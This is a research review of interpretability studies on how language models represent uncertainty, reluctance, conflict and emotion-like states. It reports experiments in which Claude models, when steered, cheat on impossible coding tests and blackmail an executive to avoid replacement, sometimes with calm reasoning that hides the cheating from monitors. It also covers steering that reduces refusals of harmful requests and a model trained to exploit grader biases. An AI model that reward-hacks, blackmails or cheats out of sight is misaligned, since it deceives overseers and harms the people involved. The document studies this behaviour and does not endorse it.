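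These features affect whether the model declines. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. But the added vector was about twice as long as the activation, which is an unnatural condition. Editing the model's weights so that no layer could write in the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

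Certain attention heads (the units in each layer that copy information between tokens) retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. The feature seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts about a name, as well as how it words its reply.

The model's answers about its own knowledge were less accurate. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes". Steering with the known and unknown features shifted these answers in the expected directions, but only slightly when the name was unknown. A researcher who relied on the model's "yes" would therefore miss information that helps determine whether the model declines to answer.

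Ferrando and colleagues also looked for uncertainty about individual answers. They excluded the questions that an older Gemma model declined and compared its right and wrong answers to the rest. One feature, active just before the reply, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire under investigation. It may therefore represent the general idea of something being unknown, whether to the model or to the people in the text.

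### Declining by default

A 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that the model declines to answer by default unless something overrides that default. The analysis used attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence each other as the model produces an output. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. They received input from features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant, and further input from features for unfamiliar names.

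With Michael Jordan, features for a known name and a known answer suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. It also guessed when they asked about Batkin without the assistant format, answering pickleball. This is consistent with post-training having taught the assistant character to decline by default.

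The account is incomplete, because activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects. But it explains one kind of error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. The name was apparently familiar enough to stop the model from declining even though it lacked the fact it needed, so "familiarity" is a better name for this state than "certainty".

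Both studies also suggest that post-training builds on what a base model has learned. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found in the base model also affected refusals in the chat model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that on prompts testing whether the model admits ignorance, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active over post-training.

### When a model does not act on what a probe can read

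A model may represent that it can't answer a question and still answer it. A 2026 experiment tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,369 questions, about 1,030 of which had no knowable answer, for example because they were about the future or matters of opinion. A linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with about 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions had almost nothing to do with what the probe measured.

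The unanswerable questions that the model answered were, on average, slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the probe's direction than the ones it declined, so a weak signal doesn't explain why it answered them. It may have done so because training rewarded helpful-looking answers. The direction may also represent something other than unanswerability. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while other researchers compiled the unanswerable ones, and a probe could detect the difference in style. Answering an unanswerable question is not always a mistake, since a model can say something sensible about the meaning of life. The experiment did not alter any activations to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

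*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in medical triage. The researchers gave models 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 45% of the hazards, although a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the errors. They tested one of these on another model, Steerling-8B, whose built-in medical concepts can be adjusted directly.

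| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting built-in concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Strengthening autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at layer 22 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering from missed towards detected hazards, strongest setting (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method did more good than harm, and it left 76% of the errors uncorrected. At a tenth of the strength, it corrected five errors, compared with seven for a random direction.

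Basu and colleagues probably overstate their result when they conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to act on. They get their gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different quantity. The mix of cases is also a problem. Doctors wrote 200 of them, of which 132 were hazardous, and the other 200 were real patient messages, of which 12 were hazardous. A probe that could tell only which source a case came from would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The true gap between what the model represents and what it does may be smaller, though the failed corrections show that information found in a model is not always easy to use.

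### What the middle layers add to the output

A probe for uncertainty may only be reading the model's output confidence from an earlier layer. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tests how much of a probe's signal remains after removing output confidence. The test measures the model's loss at each token of ordinary text. Loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

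Carmichael trained a linear probe on middle-layer activations to predict whether the loss would be higher than expected from the model's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gave to any next token. Carmichael then ranked tokens by probe score and by loss, removed from both rankings whatever confidence and activation length could explain, and correlated what was left. Across 14 models, these controls reduced the correlation by an average of 60.3%. Much of what a simple probe detects is therefore available from the output probabilities.

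The output-controlled measure goes a step further. Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the final layer's activations, and removed what its predictions explained as well:

r = corr(probe score, loss | confidence, activation length, final-layer prediction)

A positive value means that the middle layers contain information about upcoming errors that these readings of the output miss. The table gives the correlations for eight of the models.

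| Model | Controlling for confidence and length | Also controlling for the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |

The signal nearly or completely vanishes in the last four models. Carmichael reports trying more flexible probes on three of them, and these did not recover it. Pythia is a family of models trained on the same data, with checkpoints saved during training, so Carmichael could also see when the signal disappeared. In Pythia 1.4B, it was strong early in training and then faded, even as the model got better at predicting text.

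The title claims more than the evidence supports. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, attention heads and entries per activation, yet only one has the signal, so training must matter too. The measure also covers only errors in predicting the next token. A probe could still detect unanswerable questions in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, so a model without this signal may still have information about what it can answer. As Carmichael notes, the measure also doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe can read.

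The signal has some practical value where it exists. When Carmichael let the probe flag 20% of question-answering cases, it caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence alone had missed.

### Confidence, perceived risk and awareness of being tested

Besides uncertainty about one answer, a model might represent how capable it is in general or how much a mistake would matter. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for six such states. They use "functional metacognition" to mean internal variables about a model's own situation that affect how it reasons. Three of the states are relevant to hesitation: self-assessed capability, perceived risk and awareness of being tested.

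For each state, the researchers put one of two sentences before the same question. To vary self-assessed capability, they told the model either that it was an experienced mathematical expert or that it was a small model that often makes mistakes. To vary perceived risk, they described the task either as safety-critical or as practice with no stakes. Probes distinguished the two versions with 80% to 88% accuracy in Qwen3-14B, and almost perfectly in Qwen models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters.

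These probes may only be detecting the added sentences. In the 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was already 95% for perceived risk and 90% for self-assessed capability after the first layer, before the model had done much computation. Li and colleagues argue that the probes don't rely on a shortcut, because they also worked on a new set of factual questions. But those questions followed the same added sentences, so a probe that recognised the sentences would have worked there too. The researchers also found that the six directions were nearly at right angles to each other, as one would expect from six unrelated pairs of sentences.

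The steering results are more informative. In Qwen3-14B, steering towards higher self-assessed capability raised accuracy on maths problems from 25% to 44%. The direction for awareness of being tested had the opposite effect to the one expected, making replies more informal in two of the models. The direction for the audience's expertise had almost no effect when added alone, although probes read it well, so it looked like information that the models carry without using. (When the researchers added all six directions at once, the largest model did adapt more to an expert audience, but they tested this on only 16 questions.)

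This is some evidence that a confidence-like direction affects how well a model reasons. It does not show that the model's confidence changes with the difficulty of a question, because the prompt supplied the confidence in every case. A researcher could test whether it does by removing the sentences added to the prompt and checking whether the capability reading predicts which problems the model gets wrong.

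### Reluctance

Very little published work seems to treat reluctance as distinct from uncertainty. Most studies of refusal compare requests a model declines with requests it answers, so they can't show whether it answered some of them reluctantly. The task preferences that developers measure are related, but a model may prefer one task without being reluctant to do the other.

The closest evidence is a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which used 129 questions with two possible answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm. The base model still scored 100% with these statements, so post-training must have introduced the behaviour or at least brought it out.

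The model still represented the correct answer when the harmful statement was present. In about 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But a "refuse and redirect" feature, combined with features for harmful content, lowered attention to the correct option in the heads that normally select it and pass it forward. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%.

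This matches the prediction for reluctance quite well, because the answer is present, something suppresses it, and removing the suppression restores it. But "reluctance" may imply too much deliberation. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the model's 48.1% could mean that it withheld the answer about half the time, or that its mechanism for choosing an answer had stopped working properly. The two options received similar amounts of attention, which favours the second explanation. A model that deliberately misled the user would probably score well below 50%. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of question, and it does not cover cases where a model is reluctant but still gives the right answer.

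### Conflict and answer thrashing

Some competition between processes is normal. In the Batkin example, one set of features promoted the name of a sport while another promoted an apology, and the model apologized. Describing hesitation as conflict is useful only if the competition is close enough to affect the reply, for instance by making the model switch between answers.

The clearest published case of hesitation is what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", which it saw while training Claude Opus 4.6. In one example, the model was calculating the area of a triangle. It repeatedly solved −½S = −12 correctly, getting S = 24, but kept writing 48. It noticed the mistake, apologised, wrote 48 again, switched to capital letters, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. It then calculated 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer.

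The cause seems to have been an error in the training answer key, which gave 48 for this problem, so the model had received higher rewards for that answer. Anthropic built an attribution graph for one of the 48s and traced it to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still processing the problem, before it had calculated anything. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Its description for one token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48".

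This is good evidence of conflict rather than uncertainty. One process had a memorised answer from the start, while the written calculation kept producing a different one. If the model had only been unsure, repeating a simple calculation should have resolved it. However, an attribution graph is only an estimate. A more direct test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then wrote 24.

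Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos Preview also thrashed when there was no wrong answer key, for example over variable names in code. This suggests that any strongly memorised sequence can compete with what the model would otherwise write. Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6.

Several features related to emotion were active during thrashing in Opus 4.6, including one for panic and anxiety, one for frustration, and one for self-deprecating admissions of error. These features are not reliable detectors of conflict. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress, and in about 0.5% of training episodes. Anthropic's figures imply that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.03% of Opus 4.6's transcripts, so the panic feature was active more than ten times as often. The frustration feature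 was also active when the model was stuck on an integral and kept returning to the same point, although it was not torn between two answers.

The features could also be a response to the text, since a model that has written complaints in capital letters needs to represent frustration to continue them. The timing in Mythos Preview partly addresses this. Averaged over 40 cases, readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal once it recovered. Complaints that came later are unlikely to explain a rise at the first wrong answer. But the rise could still be a reaction to the visible mistake rather than to the conflict behind it. Comparing these cases with ordinary slips that the model corrects at the first attempt would help distinguish these two explanations.

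## Emotion-like states and their effect on behaviour

Emotion features were active while Claude Opus 4.6 switched between 24 and 48, but this doesn't show whether they affect what a model does. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on this question in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found directions for 171 emotion concepts, changed some of them while the model worked, and measured how often it cheated, flattered users or used blackmail.

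### How to build an emotion direction

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a nervous character might wipe sweaty palms on their jeans. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.

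An average like this reflects much that has nothing to do with the emotion, such as the style of short fiction. The next step therefore subtracts the mean over all the emotions:

u(e) = mean(stories about e) − mean(stories about all 171 emotions)

Some unrelated influences remained. To remove them, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found their principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which these activations vary most. They took enough components, p₁ to pₙ, to account for half the variation, and removed them from each emotion direction:

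v(e) = u(e) − (p₁ · u(e)) p₁ − … − (pₙ · u(e)) pₙ

This is ablation applied to a direction instead of an activation. The main results were similar without this step.

Subtracting the overall mean makes the 171 directions add up to zero, so some pairs must point in partly opposite ways whatever the stories contain. Which pairs do so is still informative. Joy opposes sadness, for example, while fear lies close to anxiety. The two main axes of variation roughly match valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), and correlate at 0.81 and 0.66 with human ratings of 45 of the emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect simple word embeddings to show a similar structure. Barenholtz separated 12 emotions using averaged word vectors, which suggests that they are right.

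The method is not specific to emotions. The researchers acknowledge that it could also find directions for hunger or physical soreness, which do not readily apply to a language model, and they don't claim that the model represents emotion concepts more strongly than other concepts. Finding a direction for an emotion is therefore no more evidence that the model has that emotion than finding one for hunger would be that the model is hungry. Evidence for emotion-like states has to come from how the directions affect the model's behaviour.

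### Readings that follow meaning

The Tylenol prompts differ only in the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" reading just before the reply went up and the "calm" reading went down. In a related prompt, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made no systematic difference in the early layers, but it clearly raised the "terrified" reading in later layers. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the reading must reflect more than the mood the user expresses. It might represent the danger in the situation or the alarm in the reply the model is about to write.

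Some evidence supports the second possibility. Across eight prompts, emotion readings at the colon before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with readings over the next 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. As with refusal, a reading taken just before the reply partly reflects the upcoming reply.

### Preferences between tasks

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured its preferences. They offered it every ordered pair from a list of 64 activities, 4,032 in all, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Openly admitting uncertainty scored highest, at 2,885. Formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

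The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words that described the activity. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. These correlations may partly reflect the descriptions rather than any attitude towards them, since stalking an ex-partner is a hostile act regardless of how the reader feels about it. There were also odd exceptions, such as working on something "genuinely boring", which had a slightly higher "blissful" reading than being genuinely thanked but an Elo score less than half as high.

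Steering gives better evidence. The researchers added an emotion direction, scaled to half the average length of an activation, to the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised these activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that had won half the time against another would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion directions, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

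The readings predicted preferences about equally well throughout the model, but steering with "blissful" and "hostile" had a strong effect only in the middle layers. In many layers, the information could therefore be decoded, but changing it had little effect.

It is less certain that steering changed the model's preferences, because it may instead have changed what activity the model thought it was choosing when it picked the steered option. When the researchers steered Claude with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it called the activity delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, Claude's description no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day.

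### Cheating and blackmail

Experiments with weaker steering avoid much of this problem. Sofroniew and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the task the test was meant to check. They used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so the model could cheat by checking a few of them and applying a formula, but that function would give wrong totals for other lists.

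Across the seven tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" (−0.1) and about 70% of the time when steered towards it (+0.1). Neither figure is the rate without steering. With "calm" steering, cheating fell from about 65% at −0.1 to about 10% at +0.1.

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, a company's email assistant, and reads emails showing that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. The table gives the results for one blackmail scenario and for the list task.

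| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Cheated on the list task | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 100% | 66% |

Steering is unlikely to have changed behaviour just by disrupting the model, because steering of the same strength had opposite effects depending on the emotion. The unpleasantness of an emotion doesn't explain the results either, since steering with "happy" and steering with "sad" both reduced blackmail. In unsteered runs of six versions of the scenario, those with higher "desperate" readings before the model wrote anything also tended to lead to more blackmail, though six is a small number.

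The steering did not always show in the text. In one transcript steered towards "desperate", the model cheated on the list task after composed, methodical reasoning that showed no desperation. Steering away from "calm" also led to cheating, but the text included outbursts in capital letters and an explicit question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Somebody monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen a warning only in the second case, which is why the researchers suggest monitoring activations as well. The label "desperate" may also be too broad, since a direction that makes a model cheat without sounding desperate might represent something narrower, such as pressure to finish by any means.

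Steering the model away from "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model expressed few moral reservations about it, whereas unsteered runs usually included some ethical concern even when they ended in blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues compare this to removing the model's hesitation. If they are right, the "nervous" direction restrains the model, roughly as reluctance should. But a less nervous character may also just write more confidently, and in this scenario the text it wrote confidently happened to be a case for blackmail.

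### Anger during a refusal

In the example most relevant to refusal, a user asks how to maximise engagement among a mobile game's lower-income players aged 18 to 29, who spend heavily on its chance-based features. The "anger" direction is active throughout the model's written reasoning, where it identifies the players as vulnerable and lists the ways the request would exploit them. Activation is somewhat lower during the refusal and much lower when the model offers to help with something else. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that declining may have resolved the tension.

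They found a similar pattern in transcripts from training, where the direction was active as the model refused to design features that exploit children's brain development. When a user asked about a contract but forgot to attach it, the "surprised" direction spiked instead, as the model noted the missing file. Different reasons for declining may therefore come with different emotion readings, which would fit the stylistic differences Joad and colleagues found between kinds of refusal.

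These examples can't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked them from the transcripts with the highest readings. They also don't show that anger contributed to the refusal. The reasoning contains many words about exploitation and harm, and a polite refusal contains fewer, so the reading might depend only on the wording.

Experiments on other models show that steering with emotion-related directions can change refusal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) derived one direction for valence and one for arousal from a large set of short texts labelled by emotion. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused 86.5% of a set of harmful requests. Raising arousal at a strength of 0.30 cut the refusal rate to 59.5%, and lowering arousal at the same strength increased the rate to 93.5%. Random directions changed refusal rates by no more than about three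 percentage points. The effect also appeared in two Qwen models, but only at about seven times the strength.

Anger is a high-arousal emotion, so if arousal worked the same way in Claude, anger would tend to make a refusal less likely. But its negative valence might make a refusal more likely, since steering Llama towards negative valence increased refusals on one of three sets of requests, with less consistent results on the other two. The gambling example therefore doesn't show that anger caused a refusal.

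Sun and colleagues explain their results by what they call lexical mediation. Refusals tend to open with words such as "I can't", and compliant replies with words such as "Here". The model's output vectors for these two groups of words differ in valence and arousal, so steering along those axes changes how likely one group is relative to the other. To test this, the researchers froze the scores of 21 such tokens at the values they had at the start of the reply. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random tokens had no effect.

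This control is weak because random tokens presumably have low scores already, so freezing them changes little, whereas holding "I" at its high starting score could garble the rest of the text. The explanation is still plausible for refusal, where the first few words largely determine the outcome. It is harder to apply to cheating, since no particular opening word commits a model to checking a few entries in a list.

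### Whose emotion, and for how long

The emotion directions in Claude follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, for any speaker, whereas people who call somebody desperate usually mean one person over some stretch of time. In the blackmail transcripts, the "desperate" direction was active when the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret, and again when Alex considered its own options. If Claude writes a story, the directions follow the characters' emotions and may return to the Assistant's own when the story ends.

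Some information does carry over from one token to another. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote passages in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to one of them with a word like "her", the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. The model seems to retrieve the emotion through attention when it becomes relevant, rather than keeping it active throughout.

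The probe for a lasting state, as an earlier section described, failed on ordinary documents. It did worst on dialogues in which a character feels something but talks about a neutral topic, where a lasting state would be easiest to tell apart from the emotion of the text. Every dialogue also began with a description of the character's emotion, so even a perfect score might have shown only that the model could retrieve the emotion from that description.

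The researchers also tried to isolate emotions that a character hides. They generated dialogues for 210 pairings of a real emotion with a different displayed one, such as a man who is desperate about a lost promotion but discusses it calmly. The resulting directions represented the act of hiding an emotion. The direction for anger was active when people insisted that they were not angry, and steering with the direction for fear made a frightened character deny being afraid. Steering with such directions had little or no effect on blackmail, though one would expect an increase if they represented suppressed anger or desperation.

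The anger version was also active when users insulted the assistant and it replied calmly, while the ordinary "anger" direction was not. The steering results suggest that the model represented a situation in which anger would be natural but the speaker doesn't show it, rather than that the model was secretly angry.

None of this rules out a lasting state that linear probes can't find. But in the cheating and blackmail experiments, the researchers kept adding the emotion while the model worked, which created a persistent state they had not found in the model itself. The 70% figure therefore shows what sustained desperation would do. In an unsteered transcript, "desperate" rose as the model's solutions kept failing and dropped once the cheat had passed the tests, so without steering, desperation seems to come and go with events.

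### From base model to assistant

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude with its base model, measuring the same directions at the colon before the reply. Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective", and lowered those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". "Angry" and "desperate" barely changed. When asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it, the base model wrote that it would accept the decision, while Claude wrote that there was something unsettling about obsolescence.

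Post-training produced nearly the same changes on emotionally difficult prompts as on neutral questions, with a correlation of 0.90. It therefore seems to have made the assistant more subdued in general, without teaching it new reactions to difficult situations. The changes were largest in the later layers, as one would expect if they reflect the tone of the planned reply.

Post-training changed the model's preferences less than its tone. The main exception was that the finished assistant had a much weaker preference for unsafe and misaligned activities. In both the base model and the finished assistant, emotion readings predicted which activities the model preferred, and steering had similar effects. This resembles the evidence on refusal, where base models already have much of the mechanism and post-training changes when it operates. Comparing the two models this way assumes that directions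 taken from the finished assistant mean the same thing in the base model.

### The objection from affective science

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross responded to the study in June 2026. They argue that emotions have two functions, interpreting situations and reorganising how a system responds to them, and that a system needs both to have emotions. They don't object that Claude lacks a body or feelings, and they point out that groups of people can share a collective fear that no single body contains.

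Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude interprets situations flexibly, but doubt that a fixed "fear" direction is an emotion. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no region that responded consistently and specifically to any one emotion. One reply is that a direction is a pattern across thousands of numbers, and the absence of a fear region in the brain doesn't rule out such a pattern. Goldenberg and Gross can answer that more recent work finds distributed patterns in the brain also vary between people and contexts. But a fixed direction can still allow flexible interpretation, because what activates it can vary. In one of the Claude experiments, the same sentence about an anniversary party produced a lower "happy" reading when the couple had been having a hard time.

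The second function is harder to find in Claude. Goldenberg and Gross see only a change in output, of the kind that any feature of the context can produce, and none of the shifts in attention, speed and motivation that come with fear. (They attribute the 72% blackmail rate to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, although "desperate" alone produced it.)

An earlier section explained why a fixed network could still redirect its attention. Speed also has an equivalent in the length of the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Every token passes through the same number of layers, but the chain of reasoning can be long or short, and researchers could measure whether desperation shortens it. As for motivation, steering changed what the model did over a whole task, and Goldenberg and Gross themselves list changes in the type and likelihood of responses as relevant evidence.

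They could fairly reply that an instruction to cheat would also change what the model did over a whole task, but nobody would call the instruction an emotion. An emotion would differ in producing a set of changes that occur together. The study's closest example is the effect of anger on blackmail. Mild steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the entire company and so lost its leverage. That resembles the way rage disrupts planning in people, although strong steering can also disrupt planning for reasons unrelated to emotion.

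The evidence on persistence supports the critics more clearly. Sofroniew and colleagues may be right that a model with attention does not need to keep an emotion active, but then its emotions differ from human ones in a respect that affective scientists consider part of the definition. *Functional Emotion Without Character* takes a position between the two, accepting that current models have a limited but genuine functional organisation of emotion but denying that they have character, meaning a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions. The results from Claude fit this description fairly well.

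### Emotion directions in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced some of these findings in small open-weight models, though their studies don't cover cheating or blackmail. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method from its published description and applied it to Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used nine stories per emotion and did no steering. At the best layer, the main axis of variation had a correlation with human ratings of valence of up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 in Claude. This suggests that the structure isn't peculiar to Claude, but it is weak evidence of anything like an emotional state, because word embeddings might show the same structure.

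Their differences from the Claude study are more useful to anyone planning to look for such states. In Apertus, valence appeared only in the second half of the model. In Gemma, with one set of stories, it peaked early, had nearly vanished by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only partly. Measuring two-thirds of the way through the model, as Sofroniew and colleagues mostly did, would have detected little of it. The correlation with arousal reached 0.41 to 0.45 in the two models with stories written by Gemma, but never exceeded 0.21 in either with stories written by Apertus. Part of what looks like a model's representation of arousal therefore depends on which model wrote the stories, and Claude wrote those used in the Claude study.

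In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) concluded that Anthropic's method does not transfer directly to small models, because opposite emotions never had a negative cosine similarity. The lowest value for "happy" and "sad" was 0.32. But Jeong subtracted the average activation on neutral text rather than the average over all emotions. As with the refusal directions in Joad and colleagues' study, subtracting one shared baseline gives every direction something in common, so the difference from Claude may come from the choice of baseline rather than from the models.

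Jeong also steered nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended shift in 37 of 40 cases, although stronger steering made one of the Llama models produce near-gibberish. In a similar experiment in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which text was which agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. Steering towards joy left the writing fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. An automatic classifier would probably count such text as angry, so a high success rate on tone alone doesn't show that a model is still working normally.

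## States put into words by an explainer or by the model itself

A probe for anger can't reveal a state nobody thought to look for, such as a suspicion that the user is a researcher running a test. Researchers can get a more open-ended answer by training another model to describe activations in words, or by asking the model about itself. Both methods produce fluent text whether or not it is true, so both need checks that don't depend on how plausible the text sounds.

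### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder. Training tries to make this error as small as possible:

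error = |h − R(z)|²

Here h is the activation, z is the text, and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kinds of description that lead to small errors.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

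A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

Untrained verbalisers wrote nonsense because no copy of the model had ever received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, with instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text stopped. This stage alone produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4 and also set the style of the descriptions.

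An open-ended method is useful because it can pick up states that nobody would have had much reason to train a probe for, such as "this user's first language is really Russian". Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the user's message reached the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

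### Why a false description can rebuild an activation well

The training objective does not reward descriptions for being true. Suppose an activation comes from a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the description names a king the passage never mentions. This false detail may still reduce the reconstruction error, because the name points the reconstructor towards the Joseon court.

The two copies could also develop a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information that a reader can't see. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But in some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled while the score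 kept rising.

Even a true description can leave out what matters. If a state accounts for 1% of the variance in activations, omitting it lowers the verbaliser's score by only about 0.01. What a description includes also depends on the layer. In a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded it, an autoencoder just before the middle layer produced descriptions that mentioned this aim. Descriptions from an autoencoder two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the aim of exploiting them.

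To measure how often the descriptions were wrong, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then picked out the claims about each document and checked them against the text. The verbaliser made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training even as its score improved.

Claims about the general theme of a document were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

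All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims that the model has a suspicion or a motive can't be checked this way, and invented motives may not follow the same pattern as invented details about the text, such as kings.

Editing a description gives a more direct test. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from the original and edited versions and steered the model with the difference between the two. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

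This edit put the new rhyme words into the description, so it may simply have made those words more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the model was using what the description named. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

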